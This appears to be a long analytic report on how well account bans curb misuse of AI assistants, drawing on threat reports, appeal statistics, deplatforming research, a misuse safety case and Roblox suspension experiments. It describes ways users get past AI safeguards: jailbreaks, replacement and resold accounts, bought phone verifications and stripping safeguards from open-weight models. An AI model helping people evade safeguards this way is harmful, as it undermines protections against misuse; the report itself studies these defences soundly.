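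Customers often don't get the model they pay for. Researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 combinations in all. They asked questions designed to tell models apart and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 combinations, the answers looked like a different model's. In three more, they matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

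When the researchers tested the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly failed genuine ones 3 percent of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a mistake. The results cover only three services, though, and a match with another model is strong evidence of substitution but does not prove it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37 percent through each of the three services.

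A banned user who turns to a reseller may therefore lose much of the original account's usefulness, even if the price is low. The loss is greatest for people who want the strongest model for difficult tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Buyers can reduce the risk by testing several sellers, and independent sites now check for substituted models.

Zhang and colleagues found no general tendency for resold models to be less safe. They tried several jailbreaks and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. A model that answers harmful questions badly, or isn't the advertised model, would also score lower, so Gemini's lower scores through the resellers don't show that they added safeguards.

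AI companies can't directly warn or ban a person who uses their models through a reseller, because that person has no account with them. They see only the reseller's account, which may carry requests from many customers. The reseller could pass on a warning or ban, but many resellers don't even publish terms of use.

### Operators who come back

OpenAI's reports on malicious use describe other people who treat accounts as disposable. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) is about a Russian-speaking malware developer who used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, the developer used accounts for one session each, making small improvements to the malware. The developer had probably finished with each account by the time OpenAI banned it.

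Working that way means the model starts each session knowing nothing about the previous ones, so the developer has to explain the project again. But the developer has to do this whether or not OpenAI bans anybody. If earlier bans had driven the developer to work this way, the extra effort would be a sign that bans work, but the published accounts don't establish that they did.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a similar case in which one Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to develop malware. The company connected the accounts to criminal groups after seeing posts about the work in a Telegram channel for those groups. A more discreet operator would have left less evidence of this connection.

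Some operators return even after being banned and publicly exposed. One is "Stop News", the influence operation that came back to ChatGPT for video prompts. The security company Anvilogic lists it as a repeat offender in its summary of the same October report. Anvilogic also mentions scammers who changed the style of their messages so that readers wouldn't recognise them as AI-generated, which made the scams harder for victims to spot but had little to do with keeping an account.

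Bans can also miss most of an operation. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts it traced to Russia and to a fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute. The operators had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's website, but they had made the site's articles, country reports and "sovereignty index" without OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of real academics' work. Losing ChatGPT would have made the posts slower to write or their English worse, but it would not have affected the website. The operation had reached almost nobody, so the ban had little harm to prevent.

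OpenAI says it disrupted more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. MIT Sloan Management Review's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* repeats the total. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these networks were new and how many were earlier ones under another name. The reports don't estimate what a ban cost any operator, and they record changes in method, such as throwaway accounts, much more often than changes in cost.

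All these reports share a bias, because companies can only publish the cases they caught. Suppose 100 operators return after a ban. Twenty are careless, and the company catches half of them. The other 80 are careful, and it catches one in 20. Ten of the 14 cases it can report, or 71 percent, will involve careless operators, although they were only a fifth of those who returned. Someone who read only the reports would think that returning operators make a lot of mistakes and that the company usually notices.

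Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic used its distillation report partly to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI used its November post to call on Congress for legislation. These aims help explain why the public knows much more about Chinese competitors than about returning stalkers or fraudsters, though they don't make the cases false. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them.

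The Tumbler Ridge case has the opposite bias. OpenAI's system had missed the second account, which became public because the police named its owner. Cases like this reveal failures that threat reports leave out, but only when the user did something terrible enough to make the news.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's published totals avoid the selection problem in one way, because they cover every account it banned.

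| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 bans | 1.4 | 3.7 |

Banned users have become less likely to appeal, and those who do have become more likely to win. One explanation is that Anthropic now bans many more accounts registered in bulk, whose owners don't bother to appeal, while also wrongly banning more real people. The company may also have become more willing to grant appeals.

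The 42,000 successful appeals are a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans, though Anthropic may have let some guilty users back in. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because innocent users have more reason to appeal, but some of them give up, miss the email or open another account.

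Even if Anthropic had banned all 24,000 of the distillation campaigns' fraudulent accounts in the second half of 2025, they would have made up less than 2 percent of its 1.45 million bans in that period.

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many appeals it receives or accepts, so there is no equivalent estimate for ChatGPT. The lack of figures became a problem in November 2026, when many people complained that they had lost their accounts.

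### The closures of November 2026

The complaints began on 7 November and came from people with free API accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro plans. EconoTimes labelled them unverified. Most of the users said they had received no email and learned their accounts were closed when they tried to log in. One said they had used their Pro account for five years, which can't be literally true because ChatGPT was not yet four years old, though they may have had an OpenAI account before ChatGPT launched.

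第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), which drew on other Chinese media and users' comments, reports that the ChatGPT account closures mainly affected accounts registered in bulk, bought through countries with lower prices, used through resellers or suspected of distillation. Others shared a payment card or device, which OpenAI had just begun to limit. But quite a few users said that they had used ChatGPT normally and that OpenAI's system had linked them to someone else's banned account.

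OpenAI's support account responded to the complaints by saying it couldn't handle appeals in a public forum because they involved personal account information. It told users to follow the link in the email announcing the ban or, if they hadn't received one, to use the appeal form or contact support through the help centre. It gave no reason for the bans and didn't say whether any were mistakes.

About two weeks later, OpenAI published a post on distillation that described bans on whole networks, which may explain some of the closures. But nobody has shown that those bans included the people who complained. Some may have been resellers or distillers, and others may have been innocent. Users' reports can't separate the two groups, because both have reason to say they did nothing wrong.

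A company can respond to operators who replace one account at a time by banning the whole network, but it has to identify correctly which accounts belong to that network. If OpenAI closed 20,000 accounts in a week and 2 percent belonged to people who merely shared a card, a device or an internet connection with the operator, 400 innocent people would lose their accounts.

Similar complaints have followed bans at other companies. 第一财经 mentions reports that Google banned hundreds of paying subscribers for using OpenClaw, a third-party tool, and that Anthropic closed more than 60 legitimate paid accounts at once. Some of those users had reportedly broken a rule they didn't know about. An appeal can correct a case of mistaken identity, but it is less likely to help someone who did break the rule and disagrees with it.

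## Moving to another platform or another model

A banned user may go to another service instead of opening a new account. The first company can't tell from its own records whether that person has moved or stopped. Social media researchers have tried to find out which happens, at first by studying only the site that imposed the ban and later by following people to the next site.

### On the site that imposed the ban

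In 2015 Reddit closed several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers and existed to ridicule overweight people, and a smaller community for racist abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied 25,558 people who had posted at least five times in one of these two. It matched each person with someone who used similar communities that Reddit had left open and whose account was about as old, popular and active.

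To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to find the words that distinguished each banned community from the rest of Reddit, then kept only the words that people mostly used as hate speech.

About 21 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10 percent of the matched users. For the racist community, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Before the ban, the members who stayed had used far more hate words than their matches. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for the racist community.

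Part of that fall was automatic, because the earlier figures included what members wrote in the banned communities. A better test is whether members took their hate speech elsewhere on Reddit. Members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their activity in 1,201 other communities, and members of the racist community did so in 275. The researchers found no significant rise in hate words there among either the new arrivals or the existing users, though their word lists would have missed any new slang.

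Some members left for Voat, a Reddit clone with hardly any moderation, where 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate reappeared. Chandrasekharan and colleagues wrote that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem".

Bans on famous people also reduce activity on the site that imposes them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) compared the six months before and after Twitter permanently banned the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, the commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. Tweets mentioning them fell by an average of 92 percent. Roughly 9,000 of their supporters typically tweeted about 13 percent less, and a toxicity score for the supporters' tweets fell by about 6 percent.

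Fans could still have followed the three men elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by measuring attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on any one social network. It examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, comparing those already banned with those banned later. After a year, the bans had reduced attention by an estimated 63 percent on Google and 43 percent on Wikipedia. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

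The largest case followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe and colleagues (2024) analysed tweets from more than 500,000 users during the period. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that misinformation on Twitter then fell sharply. Followers of the removed accounts shared less of it, and some other frequent sharers left voluntarily. The sample had included about 650 people who shared material from the QAnon conspiracy theory, and only about 200 of them remained two weeks later.

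McCabe and colleagues couldn't reliably say how much of this was caused by Twitter, because so much else happened that week. Other accounts may also have filled part of the gap. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the removals reduced content from the community Twitter had targeted, but that related right-wing influencers and commentators then produced a larger share of the tweets studied.

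The users who stayed on Twitter didn't become more moderate at once, either. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a political survey before the attack. The news these users shared became more extreme immediately after the removals, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Similar Reddit accounts showed neither change.

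### Following people to the next site

Members of two Reddit communities were unusually easy to track when they moved to other sites, because their leaders set up replacement websites and urged everyone to join. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a community for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting in February 2020. It had banned r/Incels, a community for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness, in November 2017. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after it.

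| Change after the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members per day | 78 fewer | 215 fewer |
| Active users per day | 4,774 fewer | 777 fewer |
| Posts per day | 14,416 fewer | 2,651 fewer |
| Daily posts per active user | 1.1 more | 7.4 more |
| Toxic share of posts about the community's usual targets | 0.9 percentage points higher | No significant change |

Posts fell by 55 percent at The_Donald and 73 percent at Incels. Among people who kept the same username, the typical person posted less after moving, by about 43 percent for The_Donald and 31 percent for Incels. The average number of posts per remaining user rose because the most active members were the most likely to move, not because the sanctions had made members more active.

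The heaviest posters dropped to about a quarter of their earlier activity, while the lightest roughly doubled theirs. This looks a lot like regression to the mean.

The rise in toxicity at The_Donald is harder to dismiss, because toxicity also rose by about 32 percent among people with the same username on both sites. The total number of toxic posts still fell. Across the whole community, the toxic share rose by 42 percent of its earlier level while the number of posts fell by 55 percent, which leaves about 64 percent as many toxic posts as before (0.45 × 1.42). This estimate is rough because the toxicity measure covers only posts that mention the community's usual targets, and it leaves out members who went to other sites.

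People seem more likely to move when the community matters more to them. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon community that Reddit banned in 2018. Members of both went to Voat.

| Estimated share of members | FatPeopleHate | GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Left Reddit altogether and joined Voat | 4% | 32% |
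| Stayed on Reddit and didn't join Voat | 65% | 17% |

The researchers estimated these shares partly from the surge in new Voat accounts after each ban, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference between the two communities remained when the researchers counted only more active members. That difference fits the distinction between casual offenders, who find something else to do, and determined users, who move to wherever they can continue. In both communities, the people who moved wrote a larger share of toxic messages on Voat than they had on Reddit.

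People banned from one site can also become more active on another. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali, Saeed and colleagues looked on Gab, a lightly moderated social network, for people with the same profile names as suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts. They used a classifier to remove coincidental matches. People posted more per day on Gab than they had on the site that suspended them, and those from Reddit became more toxic. Most of those from Twitter became slightly less toxic, but about 20 percent became much more toxic. The study started from Gab's users, so it can't show how many suspended people never went there.

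The loss of followers was enormous. The Twitter accounts had averaged 7,764 followers, while the matching Gab accounts averaged 167.

Activity on the new site can also be a misleading measure of a person's total activity. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared users of Gettr, another alternative network, who had been banned from Twitter with similar Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned group stayed on Gettr longer and was about five times as active there. But the others could still post on Twitter, so the comparison doesn't show that the bans made anyone more active overall.

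### Parler and the people who only read

The main exception to this pattern of decline is Parler, a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared Parler's users with similar people who used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble. The data came from people the Nielsen Company paid to let it track their internet use.

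| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | 7.4 points lower | 17.6 points lower |
| Other fringe networks | 10.9 points higher | 15.9 points higher |
| All fringe networks together | No significant change | No significant change |

The final comparison included only 344 Parler users, so it could have missed a modest overall fall. Still, most of the visits Parler lost seem to have gone to other networks.

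Parler may differ from the other cases because a whole network closed at a tense political moment, and its users had several close substitutes. Another difference is that the Parler study counted visits, including those of people who only read, while most earlier studies counted posts. A writer who moves to a smaller network loses readers, but a reader who moves loses very little if the same sort of material is available there.

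Someone who asks an AI model for a harmful answer is much more like the reader of a social media post than its writer. The damage done by a post depends heavily on how many people see it. If a banned person's followers fall from 7,764 to 167, that person could post ten times as often and still reach only about a fifth as many people. Islamic State supporters who kept returning to Twitter with smaller followings also lost reach. A person who wants working malware needs one good answer and no audience, so they lose no reach by moving to a less popular model.

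Some misuse of AI, such as influence operations and scams, needs an audience. The operators reach that audience through social media, email or phone, so a ban from ChatGPT doesn't cut them off from it. They can write the next post with another model and publish it from the same social media account. A ban by the social network would do more to limit their reach.

The social media studies are therefore a poor basis for optimism about AI bans, because their most encouraging results are about users losing their audience and community, and a chatbot user may not depend on either. The comparison between r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening is more useful because it suggests many casual users won't bother to move even when they easily could.

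The effect of a restriction also depends on what the next service allows. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxicity among existing users fell when Parler tightened its rules, though some people may have left for laxer networks. For AI assistants, the effect depends on how capable the other models are and how often they refuse.

### The alternatives in late 2026

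A banned ChatGPT user can open an account with Claude, Gemini or Grok within minutes. These assistants have their own safeguards, but some are weaker than others, and the user needs only one assistant that will help with a particular request. The company that runs it can also ban the user, but it has to notice the misuse itself.

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, there is no account for a company to ban. The largest models need expensive equipment, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can set rules and close accounts. But if one host rejects a user, that user can run the same model through another.

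The developer's safeguards are also easier to escape. Users can remove them from a downloaded model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes, and some models have little to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, set it on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

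Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the subject and the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the gap had averaged four months on its general index of model capability. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

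These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A model can do well on a public test because its training data included similar questions.

The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long even a perfect ban could delay a user. Suppose the best closed models became able to do some harmful task two months ago, and open-weight models are four to seven months behind. A banned user with no other access would have to wait another two to five months. If closed models could already do the task a year ago, an open-weight model can probably do it now, and the ban does little more than inconvenience the user.

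A model that is several months behind the best ones can still be good enough to cause serious harm. According to a report of 29 October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that aim would gain only a little from a better model.

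AISI calls open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But The Decoder says these models also let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs, save money and build on something no company can withdraw. The last benefit matters to anyone whose account was banned by mistake.

### When a ban could make things worse

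A ban can increase harm if it sends someone from a model that usually refuses to one that doesn't. Let $s$ be the share of a user's harmful requests that the first assistant answers, and $m$ the chance that the user moves to another model after a ban. The second model answers a share $s'$, and each of its answers is worth $w$ times as much to the user as one from the first. If the user makes the same number of requests in either place, the ban reduces harm only when

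$$m\,w\,s' < s$$

A banned user might move to a model that answers every request, with answers worth 80 percent as much as the first assistant's. If the first assistant answers 2 percent of the user's harmful requests, the ban backfires when the chance that the user moves exceeds 2.5 percent. If the user has found a reliable jailbreak and gets answers half of the time, the ban helps as long as that chance is below 62.5 percent.

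The calculation assumes that the user would otherwise have stayed and put up with the refusals. That is doubtful at 2 percent, since a determined person has good reason to leave an assistant that refuses 98 requests in 100. A ban then does little good or harm. The argument for a ban is strongest when the user has already gotten past the safeguards, because the account provides little worth taking away before then.

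If the user moves to a model on their own computer, no reviewer will see any later warning signs, and the formula also leaves out this loss.

### Do sanctioned AI users actually move?

Evidence on this kind of move is limited. In the clearest case, according to Anthropic, Zhipu employees switched to models they thought had weaker safeguards. But Zhipu is an AI company with expert staff, and it was responding to degraded answers rather than to a ban.

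The other cases are even weaker evidence that bans make users switch platforms. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, but after a refusal rather than a ban. "Stop News" seems to have used several companies' models at once, so we can't conclude that a ban pushed it towards the others. In the most serious known case, the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account with the same company.

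No published study appears to follow banned AI users across services, so the share who move could be a few percent or a large majority. It is also unclear how many of those who move keep breaking the rules. For example, someone who lost a ChatGPT account for insulting the model may use Claude only for homework.

A study like the one on Parler could narrow this down. Researchers would need a panel of people who agreed to let software record their visits to AI services, and a way to learn which of them had been banned. They could then compare the banned users with similar users who had kept their accounts. The panel would have to be very large to include enough banned users, and anyone planning a crime would be unlikely to join. The records also wouldn't show what people asked a model running on their own computer.

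### Sharing bans between companies

If people move because each company acts alone, companies could respond by acting together. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggested simultaneous action against several fringe networks after finding that closing Parler alone had achieved little. American security agencies have already recommended that AI companies share information about distillation networks.

Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, is a precedent from child protection. Technology companies use it to alert each other to accounts that may be involved in child sexual exploitation. A company that receives an alert still has to review the account under its own rules.

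AI companies could share different amounts of information:

| What companies share | What it could prevent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical signs of an organised network | A reseller or distiller moving between companies | Innocent customers of the same reseller or internet provider |
| An alert about a named account or phone number | A dangerous person starting unnoticed elsewhere | Reveals something about private conversations |
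| A ban that every company applies automatically | Any banned user with the same details moving | One mistake shuts a person out everywhere |

The privacy objection is serious because an alert about a ban can reveal what someone said in private. A company that learns a person lost an account over violent conversations knows something that person may not have told their family. The person may have been writing a novel or describing thoughts they wanted help with. If people expect companies to share such alerts, some who need help may stop asking for it.

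Companies can replace an email address or phone number with a scrambled code before sharing it, but this gives limited protection. There are few enough phone numbers that a computer can scramble them all and look for matches. Even with a stronger method, a company that finds one of its own customers on the shared list knows who that customer is, because the list is meant to help companies recognise people.

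Automatic sharing would also multiply the harm from mistaken bans. If five companies each wrongly banned one in 10,000 customers a year, a group of 10,000 people who used all five would lose an average of five accounts a year. If every company copied every ban, each mistake would close all five of a person's accounts, and the average would rise to 25. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in half a year. If other companies had copied those bans, a successful appeal would have fully restored a user's access only if those companies had also copied the reversal.

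Companies also ban people for reasons unrelated to how they would behave on another platform. Anthropic can close an account because its owner is in an unsupported country, but other companies may serve that country. A shared ban list would need to record the reason for each ban and leave out bans that matter only to one company.

A narrower system is easier to justify. Companies could share alerts only about grave matters, such as credible plans for violence, and only after a person had reviewed the case. They could delete the alerts after a fixed time. The company receiving an alert could watch the account more closely or apply stricter safeguards instead of banning it. The user could have a right to know about the alert and challenge it, unless this would endanger someone.

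Such a system would mostly catch people who reuse the same details when they sign up. People who buy a new phone verification for each account would get past it unless the companies also required identity documents.

Sharing bans among AI companies would also not stop people from running models themselves. It would make rival assistants less useful to banned users, leaving open-weight models as the obvious alternative. Switching to one could set back a user who needs the best model by some months, but a user whose request an open-weight model can already answer would mainly have to learn different software.

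## Measuring how much a ban slows misuse

A ban can slow down people who get around it, and some people give up when a project takes too long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much misuse this delay prevents. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a chosen limit. The company in the paper is imaginary, and no real company appears to have published results for its own bans in this form.

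The paper is about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It describes an imaginary company that trains its assistant to refuse to help them, filters requests and answers, and checks identities. The company suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. It reports the worst cases to the authorities.

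### Two test teams

Experts first write harmful requests that cover the steps of such a project. A red team, whose members are paid to get past safeguards, then tries to make the assistant answer these requests. The company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and records how long each tester takes.

When one of these testers would have lost an account, the company tells them and adds time to their total instead of banning them, so they still have a reason to avoid being caught. Real bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic.

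To work out how much time to add, a second team tries to get back in past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for methods the team can't legally use. Clymer and colleagues say a company needs to do this only once for each set of checks. That seems optimistic, because the market for phone verifications changes, so a figure from January may be wrong by June.

Together, the two tests give a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled. The company combines these curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

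The tests should overestimate what novices can do. Testers may start with the easiest requests, search online for jailbreaks and buy them. They earn bonuses for succeeding. They shouldn't own shares in the company, because a successful attack would delay a release that shareholders could gain from.

### From time to risk

The next step is to estimate how many people the extra time would defeat.

| Symbol | Meaning |
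|---|---|
| $r$ | Harmful requests answered so far |
| $Q$ | Requests a person makes per day when there are no safeguards |
| $E(r)$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ answers |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of causing the harm after $t$ days without the assistant |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards |
| $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant |
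| $f_T(t)$ | Distribution of how long people persist |
| $a$ | Attempts per year |
| $D$ | Average damage from a successful attempt |

Without safeguards, a person gets $r$ answers in $r/Q$ days. With them, the same person needs $E(r)$ longer to reach the same point, and then has the same chance of success:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist:

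$$R_{\text{post}}=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Replacing $p_{\text{post}}$ with $p_{\text{none}}$ gives $R_{\text{none}}$, the risk if the company had never released the assistant. The difference $R_{\text{post}}-R_{\text{none}}$ is the risk the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call its uplift.

Bans enter through $E(r)$. If $J(r)$ is the time spent getting past refusals and filters, $B(r)$ the number of bans along the way and $c$ the time needed to replace an account, then

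$$E(r)=J(r)+B(r)\,c$$

The first team measures $J$ and $B$, and the second measures $c$.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a ratio, the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. AI that raises the chance from 1 to 2 percent has the same uplift as AI that raises it from 40 to 80 percent. The difference between the two chances is more useful for judging a ban, because it shows how many successful attacks the ban could prevent.

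Most of the inputs are expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A company could at least show the uncertainty by running many simulations across the range of experts' estimates, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. It could also replace some guesses with experiments. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow.

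### An invented example

Suppose a project needs 300 answers, and a person who faces no obstacles would make 20 requests a day and finish in 15 days. The company has just banned this person and will ban each new account after ten answers, so the person must evade 30 bans, including the current one, to finish the project. In this simplified example, getting past refusals takes no time.

If replacing an account takes 15 minutes, the bans add 7.5 hours, or about one working day, and the project takes 16 days. If each replacement takes two days, the bans add 60 days and the project takes 75.

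How much harm this prevents depends on how many people would persist that long. Suppose 100 people start such a project each year, nobody succeeds without all 300 answers, and a quarter of those who get all 300 succeed.

| Kind of people | Would persist for 16 days | Would persist for 75 days | Successes with 15-minute replacements | Successes with two-day replacements | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
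| Mostly impatient | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Mixed | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mostly stubborn | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 | 10% |

The same identity check prevents nearly all of the harm from one group of users and hardly any from another. Red-team tests can't show which group a company faces, because testers are paid to keep trying.

Detecting misuse early matters as much as the identity check. If a user could get 100 answers from each account before it was banned, instead of ten, there would be three bans, and taking two days to replace each account would add only six days.

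Open-weight models limit the delay here too. If the person could finish the project in 40 days with one, bans can delay them by at most 25 days, so raising the replacement time above 20 hours adds no further delay. The equation for $p_{\text{post}}$ doesn't account for people switching to an open-weight model, because it assumes that they keep making the same requests to the same assistant. If the delays were long enough, the equation could imply that releasing the assistant had made the world safer than not releasing it.

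The baseline, $p_{\text{none}}$, should therefore include existing open-weight models. In a study of fraud, AISI found that "uncensored" open-weight models gave noticeably more help than models with safeguards, although text-based models in general gave fraudsters only limited help.

### Money, fear and shared shortcuts

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They accept that some are false, but argue that a company can choose its estimates so that any errors overstate the risk.

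One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. The cost of replacement accounts is easy to add to the calculation. If each cost $1.24, the price of a working Facebook account at the less reliable phone-verification supplier, 30 would cost about $37, which is trivial for someone with thousands of dollars.

The effect of fear of prosecution is harder to measure in days of delay. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests requiring something like a passport for access to a model with advanced biological knowledge, partly so that the authorities can prosecute would-be bioterrorists. Someone who has shown a passport may stop after the first ban, even if opening a second account would take only 15 minutes. The calculation leaves this out. It also treats the number of attempts as fixed, so it leaves out people whom the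 checks discourage from starting. Both omissions make bans look less effective than they are, which is safer than overestimating them.

Multiplying the time it takes to replace one account by the number of bans can overestimate the delay. If the two days are mostly spent waiting for approval, a person who expects bans can apply for all 30 accounts at once, so the bans add two days instead of 60. The second test team should therefore measure how long it takes to get 30 accounts and check whether a reseller would make them unnecessary.

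Another assumption is that attempts are independent. But one person may publish a jailbreak or sell ready-made accounts, which makes every other attempt easier at the same time. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a jailbreak that worked on every request. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because new projects needed time to succeed. A company that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time.

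The same reasoning applies to bans only if the company notices that replacing an account has become easier. The paper recommends that red teams keep working after a model's release, with the same access to black markets as real offenders. To cover bans, they would need to check the price and availability of accounts as well as jailbreaks.

### When one or two answers are enough

Bans can delay a project that needs 300 answers because the company has many chances to interrupt it. Someone who needs only two answers can get both from their first account before the company bans it. Even if the ban comes sooner, they need just one more account, so a two-day check on new accounts delays them by two days.

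If a user needs only one answer to cause harm, nearly all of the protection has to come from the assistant's refusal. A later ban can't take the answer back, although it may prevent a second offence. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of dangers that develop too quickly for a company to respond.

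Verbal abuse of a chatbot doesn't fit the calculation either. There is no project to complete, because each insult is itself the harm, if it harms the model at all. The useful quantity is how many insults the person sends per day. If they send $Q$ a day while they have access, lose the account after $k$ insults and need $c$ days to replace it, their long-run average is

$$\frac{k}{k/Q+c}$$

If a person sends 20 insults a day, is banned after every ten and takes two days to replace each account, their average falls to four a day. Over 75 days, they send 300 insults instead of 1,500, a drop of 80 percent. The stubborn person in the earlier example also gets 300 answers in 75 days under the same bans, which is enough to finish their project.

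If the abuser can replace a banned account in 15 minutes, they still send nearly 20 insults a day. A real abuser may calm down while locked out, which would make the ban more effective, or save up insults for later, which would make it less effective.

### Randomised suspensions on Roblox

An experiment can measure how people respond to sanctions without first estimating how long they would persist. The closest example comes from Roblox, an online platform where people build and play games. In the summer of 2024, Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, who all worked for Roblox, randomly varied how long the platform suspended people (*In Suspense About Suspensions?*, 2025).

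The study treated all accounts that Roblox had linked to one person as a single user, and started counting when the suspension began. Violations from a second linked account therefore counted as reoffending.

| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Suspensions compared | One hour and one day | One day and three days |
| People | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Reoffending rate after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
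| Reduction while only the longer suspension was running | 33% | 26% |
| Reduction 14 days after the suspension began | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Reduction 21 days after it began | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The reductions in reoffending were a third or less, relative to the group with the shorter suspension. If nobody could evade a suspension, reoffending would have fallen by 100 percent while it lasted, and Gleason and colleagues conclude that people probably switched to other accounts.

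The reduction after three weeks may not reflect a lasting change in behaviour. Each rate includes everyone who had reoffended since their suspension began, so people with longer suspensions had spent less time with full access. That difference alone could explain a gap of a few percent that shrinks as the weeks pass.

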